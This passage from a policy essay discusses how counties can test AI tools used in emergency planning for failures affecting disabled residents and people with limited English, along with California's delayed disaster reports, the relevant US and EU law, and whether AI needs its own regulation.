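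A software test starts when a message reaches the program, so it cannot show that a resident never sent one. It can also miss later failures. An alert may arrive on a phone that a resident cannot reach until her carer comes. The chatbot may give the right address in a map that a blind man's screen reader cannot read. A van may arrive on time with a lift too weak for a heavy electric wheelchair. Planners can also put the times measured with participants into their evacuation model. If the model assumes that people leave within 30 minutes but participants need 90 to pack medicines and equipment, its clearance time is too short for them.

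Eight people are too few to estimate how often a tool fails, but they can reveal common problems. If a fault affects one wheelchair user in five, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight randomly chosen wheelchair users will encounter it. For a fault that affects one in a hundred, the chance is 8%. The county needs exercises to find out what kinds of failure occur, and large software tests to measure how often the rare ones happen.

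The participants are also likely to be healthier and better connected than the residents the county knows least about. The organisers should pay participants and must not put them at risk, for example by testing a ventilator's battery while someone depends on it. The organisers should also let participants comment on the draft report, because officials may record that everyone reached the shelter but leave out that two people could not use the toilet.

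This case rests mainly on reasoning, although rehearsals have exposed faults that nobody had noticed in the written plans. New Orleans learned from its exercises that registering evacuees would probably take too long in a real storm.

### Why the lessons get lost

A county can learn from a test or a disaster only if someone records what went wrong and others read it. Since 1993, California has required its emergency services office to complete a report after each declared disaster, but the reporting delays that the state auditor criticised in 2019 have continued.

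LAist's *Why California is years late on mandated disaster reports* found in early 2026 that Cal OES had completed six reports since 2017, although more than 100 were due, and had 18 in progress. The legal limit is 180 days, but the state had still not released its Thomas Fire report more than 2,900 days after firefighters contained the fire. Its report on the 2018 Camp Fire came out ten months after the Los Angeles fires began in January 2025.

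Cal OES told LAist that large and complex disasters take longer to review properly. It had earlier blamed late reports from local agencies and a shortage of staff, since the people who write its reports also respond to the disasters. Its staffing has grown since 2019, but the state's legislative analysts could not say whether this had helped. The deadline is also unclear because the agency starts counting when a disaster is over, and a tree mortality emergency that began in 2015 is officially still under way.

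When the state doesn't publish its reports on past disasters, other counties miss good ideas as well as warnings. During the Lilac Fire of December 2017, San Diego County staffed its information centre with trained Spanish translators from several departments, and told the state this had helped it inform Spanish speakers. Nearly two years later, the California State Auditor found that Cal OES still had not issued the report that would have shared the idea with other counties. She thought the agency should publish what it had rather than wait for every local report.

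Counties have not always acted on published recommendations. Valleywide Newspaper reports that Sonoma fully carried out the auditor's recommendation to update its emergency plans, while Butte and Ventura did so partially. Sonoma also passed a law requiring a review at least every five years, which the other two declined to do. All three declined to commit to following state and federal best practice. Abel (2026) reports in *Los Angeles County after-action report identifies missteps in Palisades Fire* that when the 2025 fires broke out, the county had still not carried out some recommendations made after the 2018 Woolsey Fire.

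The state auditor's review of those fires came out on 1 December 2026. Stone (2026) points out in *State audit of response to Eaton and Palisades fires echoes earlier reports* that its findings and recommendations resemble those of earlier reviews. MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) reports that all 19 people killed by the Eaton fire died in groups of zones that received mobile phone alerts to evacuate only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived. The auditors did not establish that late alerts caused any of the deaths. They also noted that most of the 31 people killed in the two fires were over 50 or had potential disabilities, though that alone does not show that these groups were at greater risk. They recommended more targeted help for people with access and functional needs, much as the first audit had seven years earlier.

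Los Angeles County's *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations* (2025) includes a tracker of what happens to each recommendation. The county's chief executive sent a second progress report in August 2026 (Nicchitta (2026), in *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*).

A county could keep a similar list for each AI tool. Every entry would record a failure, the group it affected, the person responsible for fixing it and a date for retesting. Staff should include mistakes they caught in time, such as a mistranslated street name that an interpreter corrected before the alert went out. Suppliers update their models often, and an update can undo a fix, so the contract should require notice of every update. The county should repeat its tests after each one, using some messages it has never shown the supplier.

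### Who answers for an omission

If an AI tool leaves wheelchair users out of an evacuation, the county is still responsible to them. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to all state and local governments, and to services that contractors provide on their behalf. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act places similar duties on organizations that receive federal money. Under the federal regulations, a government must communicate with disabled people as effectively as with others and make reasonable changes to its practices, within limits of cost and feasibility. The rulings against Los Angeles and New York applied such duties to emergency plans without relying on any law about AI.

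The duties towards people with limited English are weaker. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination based on national origin in federally funded programmes, and in 1974 the Supreme Court applied it to a school system that taught Chinese-speaking pupils only in English. But in 2001, in a case about English-only driving tests, the Court ruled that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. Enforcement against unintended effects therefore depends on federal agencies. In December 2025, after the president withdrew the order on language access, the Justice Department removed the ban on unintended discriminatory effects from its Title VI regulations.

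The Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster aid, prohibits discrimination based on English proficiency, disability or economic status. But it mainly concerns relief after a disaster, so it offers less protection against a poor plan. If an alerting tool failed both a deaf resident and a Hmong speaker, the deaf resident would have the stronger legal claim.

Even a strong claim may not lead to compensation. Courts can order a county to change its plan, but people who want damages under the disability laws generally have to prove intentional discrimination. The federal appeals court that covers California accepts proof that officials knew harm to people's rights was substantially likely and failed to act as enough to show intent. California law also protects local governments from many claims about discretionary decisions in an emergency.

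These rules could discourage testing, because a county that hasn't tested its software can say it didn't know about a problem. If it measures how well the software works for deaf residents, gets a score of 60% and uses it anyway, it has created evidence against itself. A legal duty to test would remove the advantage of not testing.

One named county official should sign the test results and have the authority to switch the tool off. The contract should require the supplier to disclose known failures and let the county publish its test results. It can also make the supplier pay for some failures, but it cannot relieve the county of its duties to residents.

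#### Rules written for AI

Federal agencies have additional duties under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. An AI system counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight. It must also seek feedback from users and the public and, where appropriate, offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and senior officials can grant waivers.

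FEMA would have to apply the memorandum to a high-impact tool of its own, but a county that bought a similar tool would not, and a federal grant towards the cost would not generally change that. The memorandum also does not set a minimum result for each group. A county could still adopt the list voluntarily and add a test of the tool's results for each group.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk. These include AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical help, and AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential assistance. Suppliers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, allow for human oversight and make the systems accessible to disabled people. Before first using such a system, public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights, including which groups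 it could harm. Separately, suppliers of chatbots must generally make clear that the user is dealing with AI.

Most tools that planners use months before a disaster probably fall outside the high-risk category. A program that ranks rescue calls would be high-risk, but one that estimates clearance times or drafts a shelter annex probably would not, even if the plan left out everyone without a car. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 for uses such as dispatch, so a European buyer should confirm the current date before relying on the duties.

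#### Whether AI needs its own duties

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that it concerns the result. A wheelchair user left at home has the same claim whether the plan that omitted her came from a human planner, a spreadsheet or a neural network. Special rules for AI would also create paperwork for small offices, and a county might avoid the rules by going back to a worse method that requires no testing. Most of the failures in California, Louisiana and New York happened without AI.

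But existing law usually takes effect after the harm, when somebody sues. People cannot sue unless they know the county left them out, and a resident who received no alert cannot see the data or objective that led the tool to omit them. A fault in one supplier's tool may also affect hundreds of counties at once, whereas a careless planner affects one. The law protects people with limited English least, because they have the least chance of winning in court and may be the least likely to learn that a tool failed them.

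The first view is more convincing about what governments owe disabled residents, and the second is more convincing about how to discover a failure in time. A narrow rule could address both concerns. Before a county relies on any method, AI or not, to decide whom to warn, move or shelter, it would have to publish test results for each group and list the groups it had not tested. The rule would also cover spreadsheets, so a county could not escape it by avoiding AI. The state would need to provide shared tests for small offices. It would also need to extend equal protection to people with limited English, because publishing a score of 60% does not oblige anyone to improve it.
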